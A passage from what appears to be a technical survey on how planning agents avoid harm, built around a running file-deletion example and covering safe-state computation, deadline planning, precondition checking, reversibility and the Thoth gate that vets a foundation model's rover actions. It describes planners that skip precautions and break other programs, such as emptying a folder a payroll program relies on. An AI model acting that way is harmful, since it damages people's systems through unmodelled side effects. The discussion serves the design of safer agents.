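Intervals can also express the file agent's requirement that nobody changes Report from the start of the verification to the end of the deletion. A precondition on a single state cannot express this, but the event calculus can. In Shanahan's example, a commuter walks to Herne Hill station, takes two trains and walks to work. Shanahan first defines the journey as these four steps in order, then corrects the definition because the police might arrest the commuter at the station. The corrected version also requires that the commuter stay at each station until the next train.

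An agent can state the condition without knowing whether it holds. When the agent decides to delete Report, part of the interval is still in the future. Shanahan circumscribes Happens, so the reasoner assumes that no event occurs unless the facts require it, and Allen and Ferguson make similar assumptions about what causes events. If the agent knows of nobody who will edit the report, it therefore concludes that nobody will. Similarly, circumscribing Cancels makes the reasoner assume that events do not cancel one another unless a formula requires it.

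A model can also rule out some combinations altogether, and O'Reilly's *Concurrent Events*, a chapter of the textbook *Commonsense Reasoning*, describes two ways to do so. Ruling out a combination is right when it cannot occur, such as one robot walking into two rooms at once. It is wrong for two robots entering a lift, because the reasoner still has to predict what happens if they do, even though the designer wants to prevent it. Kvarnström and Doherty's logic TAL-Q offers a better pattern, in which passengers who try to board a plane at the same time only make requests, and a rule determines which one boards.

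### Why planners forbid interfering actions

Most planners avoid joint effects. In PDDL 2.1, the version that introduced actions with durations, two actions interfere if, for example, one changes a fact that the other needs. Gerevini and colleagues explain that such actions can never run in parallel in a valid plan. If a plan contains two such actions, LPG-td requires one to finish before the other starts.

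This rule makes sense because an action's description covers only that action. If two actions do not interfere, either order leads to the same state, so the planner can compute their joint result by applying them one after the other. Delete(Report) and ClearBackup(Report) interfere because each makes the other inapplicable, so their separate descriptions do not determine the result if they occur together. A plan that relied on exact timing would also be fragile, since machines cannot guarantee that two actions occur at the same instant.

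The rule makes planning somewhat less flexible. A planner whose only actions are LiftLeft and LiftRight will not find a way to pick up the soup bowl, because each action alone spills the soup. The designer has to add a third action that lifts both sides at once.

A more serious limitation for safety is that the rule applies only to actions in the same plan. If one planner controls both robots, it will send them into the lift separately. If each robot has its own planner, each plan contains a single Enter action and no pair to compare, so both plans are valid and the lift is overloaded. The robots could share a controller that admits one at a time, but the controller would not stop a person from walking in.

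### A test for every later step

An ordinary safety precondition covers only the immediate result of an action. That is enough when only the agent causes change, because any state in which nothing has gone wrong will stay that way if the agent stops acting. When outside events occur, things can go wrong while the agent does nothing, so the agent must also avoid states in which it can no longer prevent a loss.

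For a state s and an action a, let T(s, a) be the set of states that may follow if the agent does a in s, allowing for every outside event that could happen in the meantime. Waiting counts as an action. Let F be the set of failure states. The safe states are the largest set W that meets two conditions:

- W contains no state in F.
- For every state s in W there is an action a with T(s, a) ⊆ W.

The agent may do action a in state s only if T(s, a) ⊆ W, where T(s, a) is the set of states that could result, whatever outside event occurs, and W is the set of safe states. From any state in W, the agent always has at least one such action.

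The procedure for computing W starts with all states outside F. It repeatedly removes every state in which every action may lead out of the current set, and stops when no such states are left. It must stop if there are finitely many states. The procedure never removes a state that belongs to a set meeting both conditions, so the result is the largest such set.

Suppose a backup server keeps copies only of files that still exist on the disk. Some time after a file disappears from the disk, the server labels its copy an orphan, and later it purges the orphan. The agent has no action for restoring files. There are four states:

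| State | Where the report is | Actions and possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Both | On the disk and on the server | Wait → Both; Delete → CopyOnly |
| CopyOnly | On the server | Wait → CopyOnly or Orphan |
| Orphan | On the server, awaiting purge | Wait → Orphan or Purged |
| Purged | Nowhere (failure) | Wait → Purged |

The procedure starts with the states Both, CopyOnly and Orphan. In the first round it removes Orphan, because waiting is the only action there and may lead to Purged. In the second round it removes CopyOnly, because waiting may now lead out of the set. The agent can stay in Both by waiting, so W contains only Both.

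CopyOnly passes any test that looks one step ahead, because the report has a backup and the next state cannot be Purged. However, the agent has no action that will prevent the eventual loss. The precondition BackedUp(Report) allows the deletion that leads to CopyOnly, but the stronger test forbids it because CopyOnly is not in W.

The result depends on which events the designer includes in T. If T includes a fire that destroys the disk and the server together, even waiting in Both may lead to failure. W is then empty, and the test rejects every action, including doing nothing. The designer has to leave some events out to get any guidance from the test.

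### Deciding whether a state is safe

The procedure above takes little time for four states, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of facts. Thirty independent facts already give more than a billion states. Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, compare ways to answer the narrower question of whether one particular state is safe. They want to test learned policies, such as neural networks that choose an agent's actions. Following earlier work by Jain and others, they look for faults, which are steps from a safe state to one that may become unsafe whatever the agent does afterwards. Deleting Report in Both is such a fault.

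One of their algorithms, Prop-U, works backwards from the failure states like the procedure above. Its running time is at worst proportional to the number of transitions, the best guarantee of any algorithm they consider. In practice it ran out of memory, because their test problems have exponentially many failure states. Some have 80 integer variables bounded by 70. Storing sets of states compactly as binary decision diagrams did not help, because the diagrams became too large after a few steps.

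TarjanSafe, from the earlier work, starts at the state in question and searches forwards for a policy that avoids failure. It often finds one after exploring a small part of the state space, but it can explore the same states repeatedly. Schmalz and Jain construct a family of problems with d layers that have only 2d + 2 states but 2^d paths for the algorithm to follow. With 30 layers, there are 62 states and more than a billion paths.

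Their new algorithm, iPI, also searches forwards, but records which states it has shown to be unsafe and changes its policy only where it has to. If it starts from Both and tries deletion first, it reaches CopyOnly, Orphan and Purged, and marks CopyOnly and Orphan as unsafe as it backtracks. It then tries waiting, which never leaves Both, so Both is safe. iPI is as fast as TarjanSafe in the best case and takes O(bmn) time in the worst case, where n is the number of states, m the number of actions summed over all states, and b the largest number of outcomes of any action.

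In the experiments, iPI and TarjanSafe performed about equally well on the earlier benchmarks, which include moving blocks, transporting packages and balancing a pendulum. iPI decided almost all cases within a second. Schmalz and Jain also added a problem modelled on the game Flappy Bird, in which a bird must keep flying past obstacles forever. On this problem, iPI scaled exponentially better than TarjanSafe for safe states. There was no significant difference for unsafe states, because either algorithm can prove a state unsafe without following every path.

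These results are encouraging for a gate, a program that checks each action before the agent performs it. A gate only needs to decide whether the states that might follow the proposed action are safe, not compute all of W. However, the algorithms assume that the agent can see the complete state and that the model lists every possible outcome.

### Acting before a deadline

The four-state example ignores how long actions and events take. Suppose the agent can restore a file from the server. If the server can purge an orphaned copy at any moment, the restore may fail, and Orphan is still unsafe. But if the server always waits at least an hour before purging an orphan, the agent can save the file by restoring it within that hour.

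CIRCA, the Cooperative Intelligent Real-time Control Architecture, plans with such deadlines. Atkins, Durfee and Shin (1996), in *Plan Development using Local Probabilistic Models*, describe a version of it for tasks such as flying an aircraft. Its planner works out which states the agent may reach through its own actions and through changes that happen with time. If some change would lead to a failure, the planner chooses an action to pre-empt it and sets a deadline. The action comes in time if

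(longest wait before the action starts) + (time until it takes effect) < (shortest time in which the failure can occur)

A separate scheduler then arranges all these checks and actions in a repeating cycle that meets every deadline. If it cannot, the planner has to choose different actions. The finished schedule runs on its own processor, so slow planning does not delay it.

For the file agent, suppose the cycle checks for orphaned copies every 40 minutes and restoring a file takes 15. The file is then restored at most 55 minutes after its copy is orphaned, within the hour the server allows. Restoring the file from Orphan now always leads to Both, so Orphan and CopyOnly are safe and the agent may delete Report. If the cycle checked every 50 minutes, the worst case would be 65 minutes and the deletion would again be unsafe. The guarantee also requires the agent to keep checking, because if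 somebody shuts it down after the deletion, the server will eventually purge the copy.

An agent with limited time cannot prepare for everything, so Atkins and colleagues estimate how likely each state is and drop the least likely ones when the scheduler cannot meet all the deadlines. Their example of an unlikely state is an aircraft flying into a tornado. If the agent ends up in a dropped state, CIRCA detects this and plans again. This is a sensible use of limited time, but the new plan may come too late, so the guarantee no longer covers the dropped states. The method also assumes that every action works once the agent starts it, which weak qualifications can make false.

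### Planning with the probability of events

Blythe's planner in *Planning with External Events* (1994) describes an outside event much like an action, with preconditions and effects, but adds the probability that the event occurs in each unit of time when its preconditions hold. For example, an unprotected package at an airport goes missing with probability 0.1 in any hour.

The planner first makes a plan that ignores events. It then looks for facts that the plan expects to stay true between steps, and for events that could change them. In the example, a package has to travel from the post office in Pittsburgh to the one in Seattle. A taxi takes it to the airport in an hour, and the flight takes five hours. Another taxi then drives from the Seattle post office to the airport to collect it. The planner finds two weaknesses in this plan:

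- The Seattle taxi may no longer be at the post office. In each hour it moves between the post office and the airport with probability 0.2. It is in the wrong place if it has moved an odd number of times, and after six hours the probability of that is (1 − 0.6⁶)/2, or 0.477.
- The package may go missing during the hour in which the taxi drives to the airport. The probability is 0.1.

If the two are independent, the plan succeeds with probability 0.523 × 0.9, or about 47%.

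Blythe's planner can repair a plan by adding a branch that continues from the unwanted outcome, adding steps that make the event's preconditions false, or rearranging the plan to leave less time for the event to happen. For the taxi, it adds a branch that skips the drive if the taxi is already at the airport. No branch can help with a missing package, so the planner adds a step that puts the package in a locker until the taxi arrives.

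Shortening the time between the check and the deletion reduces δ in the risk formula, and protecting the file during that time reduces λ. For instance, the agent could lock the file so that nobody can edit it. A branch for handling an edited file is useful only if the agent discovers the edit before it deletes the file.

The planner's success probabilities may be too high. Finding every sequence of events that could defeat a plan is NP-hard, meaning no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. Blythe's program looks for only some of these sequences. He also assumes that if an event and an action finish at the same moment, the event takes effect first, so the action's result prevails. For example, if a clean-up job deletes a backup at the moment the agent finishes writing it, the model predicts that the backup exists.

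His planner stops once the probability of success reaches a threshold, and it treats all failures alike. If the taxi is at the wrong place, the package stays at the airport and somebody can still collect it, but a missing package is permanently lost. A designer would need a separate, much stricter threshold for irreversible losses.

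## Checking preconditions before an irreversible action

An agent about to do something irreversible is often unsure whether a precondition holds. Suppose the file agent has run the backup command for Report but has not read the copy back. Let CopyGood(Report) be the fact that the copy matches the file. The agent has no evidence either way, so whether it may delete the file depends on what its designers meant by requiring CopyGood(Report).

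### Known true and not known false

A precondition may mean that the condition must be known true, so the agent needs evidence for it before acting. Or it may mean only that the condition must not be known false, so the agent may act unless it has evidence against it. The default assumptions described earlier follow the second, more lenient reading, since an agent that assumes ¬Ab(Readable(Report)) goes ahead until it learns of a fault.

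Under the lenient rule, an agent may delete a file unless it knows that the copy is bad. An agent that never reads its copies back never finds a bad one, so the precondition never stops a deletion. If one copy in a hundred is bad, about one deletion in a hundred destroys the only good version of a file. If the agent must instead know that the copy is good, it has to read the copy back before deleting the original, which catches bad copies that nobody had noticed.

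Kakas, Miller and Toni, in *Planning with Incomplete Information*, make a similar distinction for whole plans. A plan is safe if the planner's knowledge guarantees that every precondition holds and that the plan reaches its goal. It is weak if this happens in at least one of the ways the world might be. If a driver does not know whether there is petrol in the tank, turning the key is a weak plan for getting the engine running, and filling the tank first makes it safe. In another of their examples, one vaccine protects people with blood type O and a second protects everyone else. If nobody knows the patient's type, giving both is a safe plan. So an agent can sometimes meet the strict requirement without learning the missing fact. A file agent that does not know which of two servers keeps files permanently can copy Report to both.

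The strict rule is only as reliable as the agent's standard for knowledge. In the original file model, running the backup command was enough to establish BackedUp(f), so a prediction that the backup had worked counted as knowledge.

### When a check is worth its cost

Checks take time, and an agent that checks everything may get little done. Let pᵢ be the chance that condition i is false, H the harm if the agent acts anyway, and cᵢ the cost of checking. A simple rule is to check condition i when

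pᵢ × H > cᵢ

Suppose, using invented figures, that losing Report would mean 40 hours (144,000 seconds) of rewriting, and that the designers have listed four conditions.

| Condition | Chance that it is false | Expected loss | Cost of checking | Check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The copy matches the file | 1 in 100 | 1,440 s | 20 s | yes |
| The server will keep the copy for a year | 1 in 500 | 288 s | 2 s | yes |
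| Nobody plans to scrap the server this month | 1 in 5,000 | 29 s | 300 s | no |
| No other program will overwrite the copy | 1 in 10,000 | 14 s | 60 s | no |

The agent reads the copy back, looks up the server's retention setting, and accepts the other two risks. The chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is never more than the sum of their separate chances, whether or not they are independent, so the two unchecked conditions add a risk of at most 0.0002 + 0.0001 = 0.0003. If reading the copy back misses one bad copy in a hundred, that adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. If the retention setting is reliable, the listed conditions together leave a risk of at most 0.0004, or one deletion in 2,500. The rule skips a check only when pᵢ × H is at most cᵢ, so the expected harm from the skipped conditions is never more than the time the skipped checks would take. Here the expected harm is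 43 seconds, and the skipped checks would take 360 seconds.

Conditions that nobody listed add a further chance of loss, u, so the bound on the total risk is 0.0004 + u. The table doesn't help to estimate u. Reading the copy back reduces u somewhat, because the comparison detects a bad copy even when the designers never thought of the cause. It doesn't reduce the risk from dangers that leave the copy intact.

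The rule can fail if designers divide a condition too finely. Suppose they replace "the copy matches the file" with 2,000 separate causes of a bad copy, each with a chance of 0.000005. Each cause has an expected loss of 0.72 seconds, so the rule would skip a 20-second check for every one of them, although the causes together spoil one copy in a hundred. The rule should compare the time a check takes with the combined expected loss from everything the check would detect.

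It can also be hard to assign a value to an irreversible loss. *Epsilon-Safe Planning* (Goldman and Boddy, 1994) instead has the user set a limit ε, and the planner looks for a plan that succeeds with a probability of at least 1 − ε. The idea comes from the engineering of risky systems, where a full account of costs and benefits may be infeasible or undesirable. If the limit for a deletion were 0.0002, the file agent would have to ask the administrator about the server as well, even though asking is not worth 300 seconds under the price rule.

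Goldman and Boddy also show how far off a probability can be if the planner wrongly assumes independence. In their example, a skier can choose between two resorts. There is a 0.1 probability of a blizzard, and any given road is blocked with probability 0.9 in a blizzard and 0.001 otherwise. Each road is blocked about 9% of the time, so a planner that treats the two roads as independent estimates that both are blocked 0.8% of the time. If one blizzard covers both roads, both are actually blocked 8.1% of the time. Designers make the same mistake if they keep two backups in one building and multiply the chances of losing each to estimate the chance of losing both.

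The simple rule also ignores the option of not acting at all. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, study agents that act on stored information that may be out of date, and they include this option. Their starting point is that a check is worth something only if its result could change what the agent does. Suppose that keeping a file unnecessarily costs 1 euro, a check costs 10 cents, the copy is bad with a probability of 1%, and the check is right 95% of the time for good and bad copies alike. Their formulas then give three ranges:

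- If losing the file would cost less than about 17 euros, the agent should delete it without checking.
- If the loss would cost between 17 and about 1,680 euros, the agent should check first.
- If the loss would cost more, the agent should keep the file and not bother with the check.

In the last range, the agent should keep the file whatever the check finds. When the check approves a copy, the chance that the copy is bad falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,900, but for a file worth 5,000 euros, deletion would still cost more on average than keeping the file. A better check would change this, and one that was always right would be worth making no matter how valuable the file was.

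Wang and colleagues tested a selective gate based on this reasoning in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps in which an agent carries out tasks. An agent that never checked anything completed 35.5% of its tasks, and 19.0% of the cases the gate could assess ended in a harmful action. Checking everything reduced harm to 6.3% but also lowered task success to 11.0%. The selective gate reduced harm to 7.9% and completed 28.0% of tasks. On another set of simulated tasks, ToolSandbox, the selective gate let no harmful actions through, while an agent that checked everything still took harmful actions in 23.7% of cases. These results count only the harms that the simulators' designers modelled.

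### Actions that the agent cannot undo

Estimating H for every action is a lot of work. Designers can instead sort actions by whether the agent can undo them, though this is harder than it sounds. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) divides the actions of software agents into five classes: those with no effect, those the agent can undo exactly, those it can make up for at a limited cost, those that are hard to recover from, and those that are irreversible. To undo an action exactly, the agent needs a full record of the earlier state and must be able to write that state back without help, and no outsider may have seen the change or acted on it.

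Their experiments show that an undo command may not meet these requirements. After a program edited a file, another writer changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the other writer's work in every test. A procedure that merged the changes preserved that work, and it left the file unchanged when both had edited the same line. In a database, undoing the creation of a table also deleted a row that somebody had since added, although the database then looked as it had before the agent acted. These tests are small and hand-picked, but one counterexample is enough to show that an undo command can destroy work. An action that the agent can undo now may become irreversible once other people build on its result.

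The classes are uncertain. Sufi reviewed 148 of the draft labels with AI help, agreed with 75, placed 67 in a higher class and placed six in a lower one. This was not an independent review, but it suggests that people may often disagree about where the line between classes lies.

*Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) argues that an agent should check before reversible changes too. In its example, a cookie banner covers a web page and absorbs a click meant for the email field. The click is easy to undo, but it never reached the field, so every later step works on an unchanged page. The paper also notes that there may be no way to undo a step. This is a good argument for checking before reversible actions when a check takes little effort, but checking afterward would also catch the lost click.

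### Guessing when a mistake can be undone

Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics*, apply the strict rule to irreversible actions and the lenient rule to the rest. They simulate an outpost near the Moon's south pole, where a rover repairs equipment and delivers cargo without a crew. A foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model) proposes the rover's actions, and a program called Thoth controls which ones are carried out.

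In one mission, a power unit has tripped because a module inside it has failed. The inventory lists a spare, but the spare does not work. A neighbouring unit has good modules, but it is switched on, and pulling a module from a live unit permanently damages the connector. The rover needs permission from Earth to do this. A reply takes about five minutes, and the rover loses contact when Earth sets. The only other operation that counts as irreversible is handing over cargo at its destination, where the cargo locks into place.

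Thoth keeps a knowledge state in which each fact is true, false or undecided. The state starts with surveyed facts, such as the positions of the equipment, and only observations can change it. A sensor reading sets a fact to the value read. After an action, Thoth uses physical measurements to mark each expected effect true if they confirm it, false if they refute it, and undecided if they are inconclusive, even if the fact was previously marked true or false. For example, if the rover puts an item down outside the camera's view, the item's location may become undecided. The inventory and the statements generated by the foundation model never enter the knowledge state. The model receives the inventory only as a source of guesses.

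The rule for admitting a proposed action is then

```
reversible action:    no precondition is known false
irreversible action:  every precondition is known true
```

If the model proposes an irreversible action with undecided preconditions, Thoth finds the quickest set of observations that settles all of them in time. Reading the serial plate at a stand takes 5.7 seconds and shows whether the stand is occupied and by which item. A request to Earth takes 308.5 seconds. If no observations can settle the preconditions in time, the rover stops and reports which action it could not justify. The rover may try a reversible action once on a guess, but if the attempt fails, it has to check the guess before relying on it again.

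### What Theorem 1 assumes

Huang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the rover never performs an irreversible action while one of its preconditions is false. This holds however bad the planner is and however wrong the inventory. Theorem 1 assumes that:

- the surveyed facts are true at the start;
- actions change only the facts listed among their effects, and observations change nothing;
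- the only facts that change without the rover are in a designated set, such as breaker states, which Thoth reads from the equipment before every action;
- none of those facts changes between the reading and the action;
- sensor readings are correct, and so are judgments about effects whenever they are conclusive.

The proof is by induction, like the one for the dont-disturb rules. The surveyed facts are true, and each later update records either a correct value or "undecided", so every fact that Thoth marks as true is true in the world. Thoth runs an irreversible action only when it has marked all the action's preconditions as true, so those preconditions hold in the world.

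The earlier proof also required the model to predict the effects of every action correctly. Theorem 1 allows actions to fail, because Thoth records what the sensors detect rather than what the action should have done. The designers must test the sensors and make sure the lists of effects are complete, but they do not have to verify the foundation model. This is an advance, but the qualification problem makes complete lists hard to obtain.

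### The simulated trials

Huang and colleagues compared their mixed rule with two uniform rules modelled on earlier planners. One requires preconditions to be known true before the agent takes any action. *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions* (2014) describes a planner that works this way. The other rule allows any action whose preconditions are not known to be false.

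The first trials used a simplified simulation, with a search program in place of the foundation model. An irreversible action counted as hazardous if the rover performed it while at least one of its listed preconditions was false. With perfect sensors, the mixed rule led to no hazardous actions in 21,000 trials, even when every plan containing an irreversible action had a deliberate fault or every inventory entry was wrong. Checking before every action also led to none, so all the protection comes from the strict treatment of irreversible actions.

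Under the lenient rule, the rover performed a hazardous action in between 7.4% and 8.3% of trials, however often Huang and colleagues inserted faults into the plans. They replayed all 2,033 of the rule's hazardous trials, including those with imperfect sensors, and looked for the source of each false precondition:

| What the rover knew about the false precondition | Trials |
|---|---|
| Nobody had ever checked it | 1,405 |
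| An inconclusive measurement had left it undecided | 616 |
| It relied on a false inventory entry | 12 |

None of the false preconditions came from a fault inserted into the plans. The planner accepted undecided conditions, so it did not have to check them. Without inserted faults, only 48 of its 1,938 plans with an irreversible action included an observation beforehand.

The simulated world satisfied the assumptions of Theorem 1, so the theorem predicts the result of zero hazardous actions in 21,000 trials. This is evidence that the program implements the rule correctly, but not that a real rover would meet the assumptions. The trials with faulty sensors are more informative. The mixed rule still led to no hazardous action in 5,000 trials in which up to 2% of readings were wrong. There were two hazardous actions in 1,000 trials at 5%, and four at 10%. In a more detailed simulation of the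 rover, 0.72% of readings were wrong. However, the faulty-sensor trials drew errors independently, and a shadow across the work area could spoil several readings at once. The error rate also varied by sensor. Three of the 64 readings (4.7%) of what the gripper was holding were wrong.

The detailed simulation used a foundation model as the planner. In 58 runs under the mixed rule, the model proposed an irreversible action with an undecided precondition 19 times, and the researchers inserted four more such proposals. Thoth withheld all 23. In 36 runs under the lenient rule, the rover carried out all 21 such proposals, and eight were hazardous. It removed two modules from a live unit and six times handed over cargo onto an occupied stand, which left the cargo on the ground where the rover could not pick it up.

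### The price of checking everything

Huang and colleagues measured each run's duration relative to the fastest successful run on the same mission. They compared 27 runs under each rule on nine missions with faults or other complications.

| | Mixed rule | Known true before every action | Not known false for any action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs, of 27 | 25 | 25 | 24 |
| Median time ratio | 1.10 | 1.50 | 1.13 |
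| Median number of physical actions | 24 | 32 | 21 |

The mixed rule and the rule of checking before every action each spent 39.9 seconds in total on checks before irreversible actions. Checking before every action required 21 more checks, but these took only 68.6 seconds over all 27 runs. Most of the difference in time between the two rules therefore came from extra actions around the checks, such as putting an item down to free the gripper to read a plate. The mixed rule sometimes requires such actions too. In a delivery where three items were mixed up in the inventory, its median run took 1,177 seconds, against 412 under the lenient rule. The necessary check took 5.7 seconds, but the rover had already picked up the cargo and had to put it back first. All these times exclude the foundation model's computing time, which was typically 744 seconds per run under the mixed rule.

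Checking before every action also made some missions impossible. In 328 trials with perfect sensors, the rover reached its limit on planner calls without finishing, and in 319 of them it did not know whether its gripper was empty or what it was holding. To identify an item in its gripper or to empty the gripper, the rover has to put the item on a stand, and under this rule it must first know that the stand is free. To learn that, it has to read the plate there, which requires an empty gripper. Huang and colleagues searched exhaustively from 30 such states and found no valid plan from 29 of them. Under the mixed rule, the rover can try a stand that may be occupied, and in their model a failed attempt changes nothing.

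A file agent could get stuck in the same way if it may write to a drive only when it knows the drive has free space, but can find this out only by writing a test file. To avoid this, the agent has to be allowed to take some actions whose preconditions it has not verified, and reversible actions are the natural choice.

Two studies of software agents support strict checking. In *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues (2026) tested agents that handled banking requests and had to confirm a customer's identity before changing any records. When the tools blocked changes without this confirmation, none of 467 changes was unauthorised, and the agents completed as many tasks as before. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes gates that query an airline's database before each change and compare the proposed change with the airline's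 rules. The gates prevented a meaningful share of otherwise unnoticed errors, and the gain held up on a separate set of tasks. Both studies checked changes whether or not they were reversible. When a check is only a database lookup, there is little reason to limit it to irreversible actions.

### What counts as hazardous

In the lunar trials, an action counts as hazardous only if it is irreversible and has a false listed precondition, so the count leaves out other permanent losses. Picking up and putting down items are classed as reversible, but in the detailed simulation the rover dropped an item 10 times in 196 such actions. The rover cannot pick anything up from the ground, so an item that falls there is permanently out of reach. Five runs under the mixed rule ended because an item had come to rest away from any stand.

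The definition of an irreversible action causes a related problem. Huang and colleagues classify an action by what happens when its preconditions hold, and they assume that a reversible action with a false precondition does nothing. Suppose the file agent can restore files from a backup. If CopyGood(f) is a precondition of Delete(f), every deletion that meets it can be undone, so Delete(f) counts as reversible. The rule then lets the agent delete a file on the guess that its copy is good, and if the guess is wrong, the file is lost. In Gupta's case, moving files was also reversible as long as the folder existed. A designer using this rule on a computer should therefore classify each action by the worst it can do when its preconditions are false.

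Theorem 1 also assumes that nothing changes between the reading and the action, although outside events can cause changes. It covers only the preconditions that the designers listed. If a cracked stand collapses under the cargo a minute after the handover, but no listed precondition covers cracks, the handover was not hazardous by this definition. More trials in the same simulation would not reveal the danger, because the simulated stands never crack.

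## Dangers the action model leaves out

An agent that searches for plans is more likely to run into an unlisted danger, such as the cracked stand, than one that follows a fixed procedure.

### How search finds the gaps

Suppose an administrator has a script that empties the folder Temp every Friday. The script probably ignores some important conditions, but it does the same thing every week. If another program had needed something in Temp, it would have failed after the first Friday, and the administrator would have changed the script. After a year the script is fairly safe, even if nobody can say exactly why.

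Now suppose the file agent has the goal of freeing 50 GB. The folder Archive holds 60 GB of old files, all with verified backups. A payroll program reads Archive every night, but the action model has no fluent for which programs read which folders. The agent could reach its goal in several ways:

| Plan | Actions | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Empty Archive | 1 | Frees 60 GB, and the payroll program fails that night |
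| Empty Temp, then compress Videos | 2 | Frees 55 GB, and the payroll program keeps working |
| Copy Archive to another drive, point the payroll program to the copy, then empty Archive | 3 | Frees 60 GB, and the payroll program keeps working |

A planner that minimises the number of actions will empty Archive. Every safety precondition holds, because every file has a good backup. No files are lost, but the salaries may be late.

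The planner has no reason to include the precaution in the last plan, because pointing the payroll program to a copy adds an action that achieves nothing in the model. The same is true of any precaution against a danger the model does not represent, so a planner that looks for the plan with the fewest actions will leave such precautions out whenever it can.

Optimizing can make an agent much more likely to choose a dangerous plan, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose each possible plan has a 5% chance of involving an unlisted danger, independently of the others. A plan picked without optimizing is then dangerous 5% of the time. Now suppose a planner chooses whichever of 20 plans scores best on its objective, and that skipping a precaution always makes a plan score better than all the safe ones. It will choose a dangerous plan whenever there is one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰,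 or about 64%. Real cases lie in between, since some dangerous plans also score poorly. Giving the agent more actions normally makes it more useful, but also gives it more ways to find a dangerous shortcut.

Many planners stop at the first plan they find instead of searching for an optimal one, but that plan is often short and so has little room for precautions. Planners are easier to correct than scripts, though. Once somebody adds the missing condition to an action, every later plan satisfies it, whereas an administrator with fifty scripts has to correct each one.

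### Models that nobody wrote by hand

In their 2022 position paper *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, Klassen, McIlraith and Muise argue that the risk will grow as planners use models learned from data. Designers have usually written the model and the goal together, so the goal mentions whatever matters in the model. With a learned model, the person who states the goal may never have looked at the model.

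They describe several ways this can go wrong, most of which have a counterpart in the file example. Somebody who asks for 50 GB may not think of the payroll program. She may not know that the model has a fluent InUse(Archive), or she may think it means that some program reads the folder regularly, when it means that a program has the folder open now. The model may have no such fluent, or it may wrongly predict that emptying a folder never affects other programs. If she has no training in planning, she may expect the agent to fill in what she left unsaid, as a colleague would.

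A person who writes a model by hand has to think about the relevant part of the world and knows what each fluent means. That protection disappears when a program learns the model. But a learned model may contain many more fluents than a designer would write. A model learned from a server's logs may well record which programs read which folders. A planner could then detect that emptying Archive affects the payroll program, although the user never mentioned that program.

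Klassen and colleagues point out that this works only if the learning algorithm keeps such fluents and learns more of an action's effects than the goal requires. They also suggest that agents monitor side effects while carrying out a plan, and they discuss earlier proposals for involving users, in which a planner asks which changes are acceptable or offers several plans to choose from. A user who knows about the payroll program could reject the first plan even if the model cannot represent the problem. But this takes human effort for every plan, and it fails if the user does not know about the problem either.

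### Changing as little as possible

A dont-disturb rule protects only the facts that a designer names. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), start from the other end and treat any change that the goal does not ask for as a side effect. They define three objectives:

- A fluent-preserving plan has as few side effects as possible. The planner compares the last state with the first and counts the facts that have changed.
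- A goal-preserving plan leaves as many as possible of other agents' goals within reach. The designer supplies a list of these goals.
- A policy-preserving plan leaves as many as possible of the other agents' existing methods working. The designer supplies a list of goals together with the usual way of reaching each one.

In one example, a robot truck has to drive to a factory, and it leaks oil on every square it touches. Animals cannot enter an oily square. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. The direct route would cut the animals off from all three. The truck can clean up to three squares, and if it cleans the right ones, the beaver can still reach the tree and the raccoon can reach the fountain by a different path than usual.

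The planner can handle such objectives as soft goals, which a plan may miss but earns a reward for achieving. Klassen and McIlraith give the simplest version in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Preliminary Report)*. Each fact that is true at the start earns one point if it is still true at the end. Each fact that is false at the start, and that the goal does not mention, earns one point if it is still false. The planner looks for a plan that reaches the goal with the most points.

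The 2022 paper turns these rewards into costs so that an ordinary cost-minimising planner can solve the problem. Once the planner has reached the goal, it performs a special action that rules out any further ordinary actions. It must then check off every fact that is not part of the goal, at a cost of 0 if the fact is unchanged and 1 if it has changed. Ordinary actions cost nothing, so the planner will choose a longer plan if it changes fewer of these facts.

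To check whether other agents can still reach their goals, the planner saves a copy of the state after the truck has finished. It then acts as the beaver and tries to reach the tree, restores the saved state, acts as the raccoon, and so on. Giving up on a goal adds a penalty equal to the weight the designer assigned to it. For policies, the planner uses regression to find the condition under which the other agent's usual plan would still succeed, and checks whether that condition holds.

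Klassen and colleagues tested the objectives on the truck problem and on adapted versions of standard planning problems in which agents can get in one another's way. Ten of the problems are distinct, and two more repeat one of them with irrelevant objects added. Adding up the results for the ten gives these totals:

| Objective | Facts changed | Usual methods broken, of 52 | Goals put out of reach, of 27 |
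|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal only | 77 | 40 | 6 |
| Fluent-preserving | 50 | 33 | 4 |
| Policy-preserving | not reported | 11 | not reported |
| Goal-preserving | not reported | not reported | 1 |

Counting changed facts helped only a little. In one problem it made matters worse, because the plan changed two facts instead of six but made a goal unreachable that the ordinary plan had left reachable. The objectives that refer to other agents did much better, though Klassen and colleagues caution that the numbers depend heavily on the problems chosen. Goal-preserving planning was also slower, taking between 14 and 97 seconds per problem, compared with about half a second for ordinary planning. Tripling the number of objects in one problem raised its translation time from about one second to about 50.

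Counting changes performs poorly because it treats every change as harm. Suppose the designers of the file agent forgot to make BackedUp(f) a precondition for deletion, and the goal is Deleted(Report). Deleting the report has one side effect: the report is no longer on the disk. Backing it up first adds a second, because BackedUp(Report) also becomes true. The fluent-preserving plan therefore deletes the report without a backup. Most protective actions change something, so an agent that minimises change has a reason to avoid them. Designers can give some facts more weight than others, but they have to know which facts matter.

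The goal-preserving objective gives the right answer here. Suppose the designers list one goal for the report's owner, opening the report, and the owner can restore files from backups. If the agent deletes the report without backing it up, the owner can no longer open it. If the agent backs it up first, the owner can restore and open it, so the planner includes the backup even though nobody wrote a rule about backups. The same goal would also discourage the agent from moving the report to a locked folder or changing its password. The main attraction of the method is that it may be easier to list what people will want to do than everything that could prevent them from doing it.

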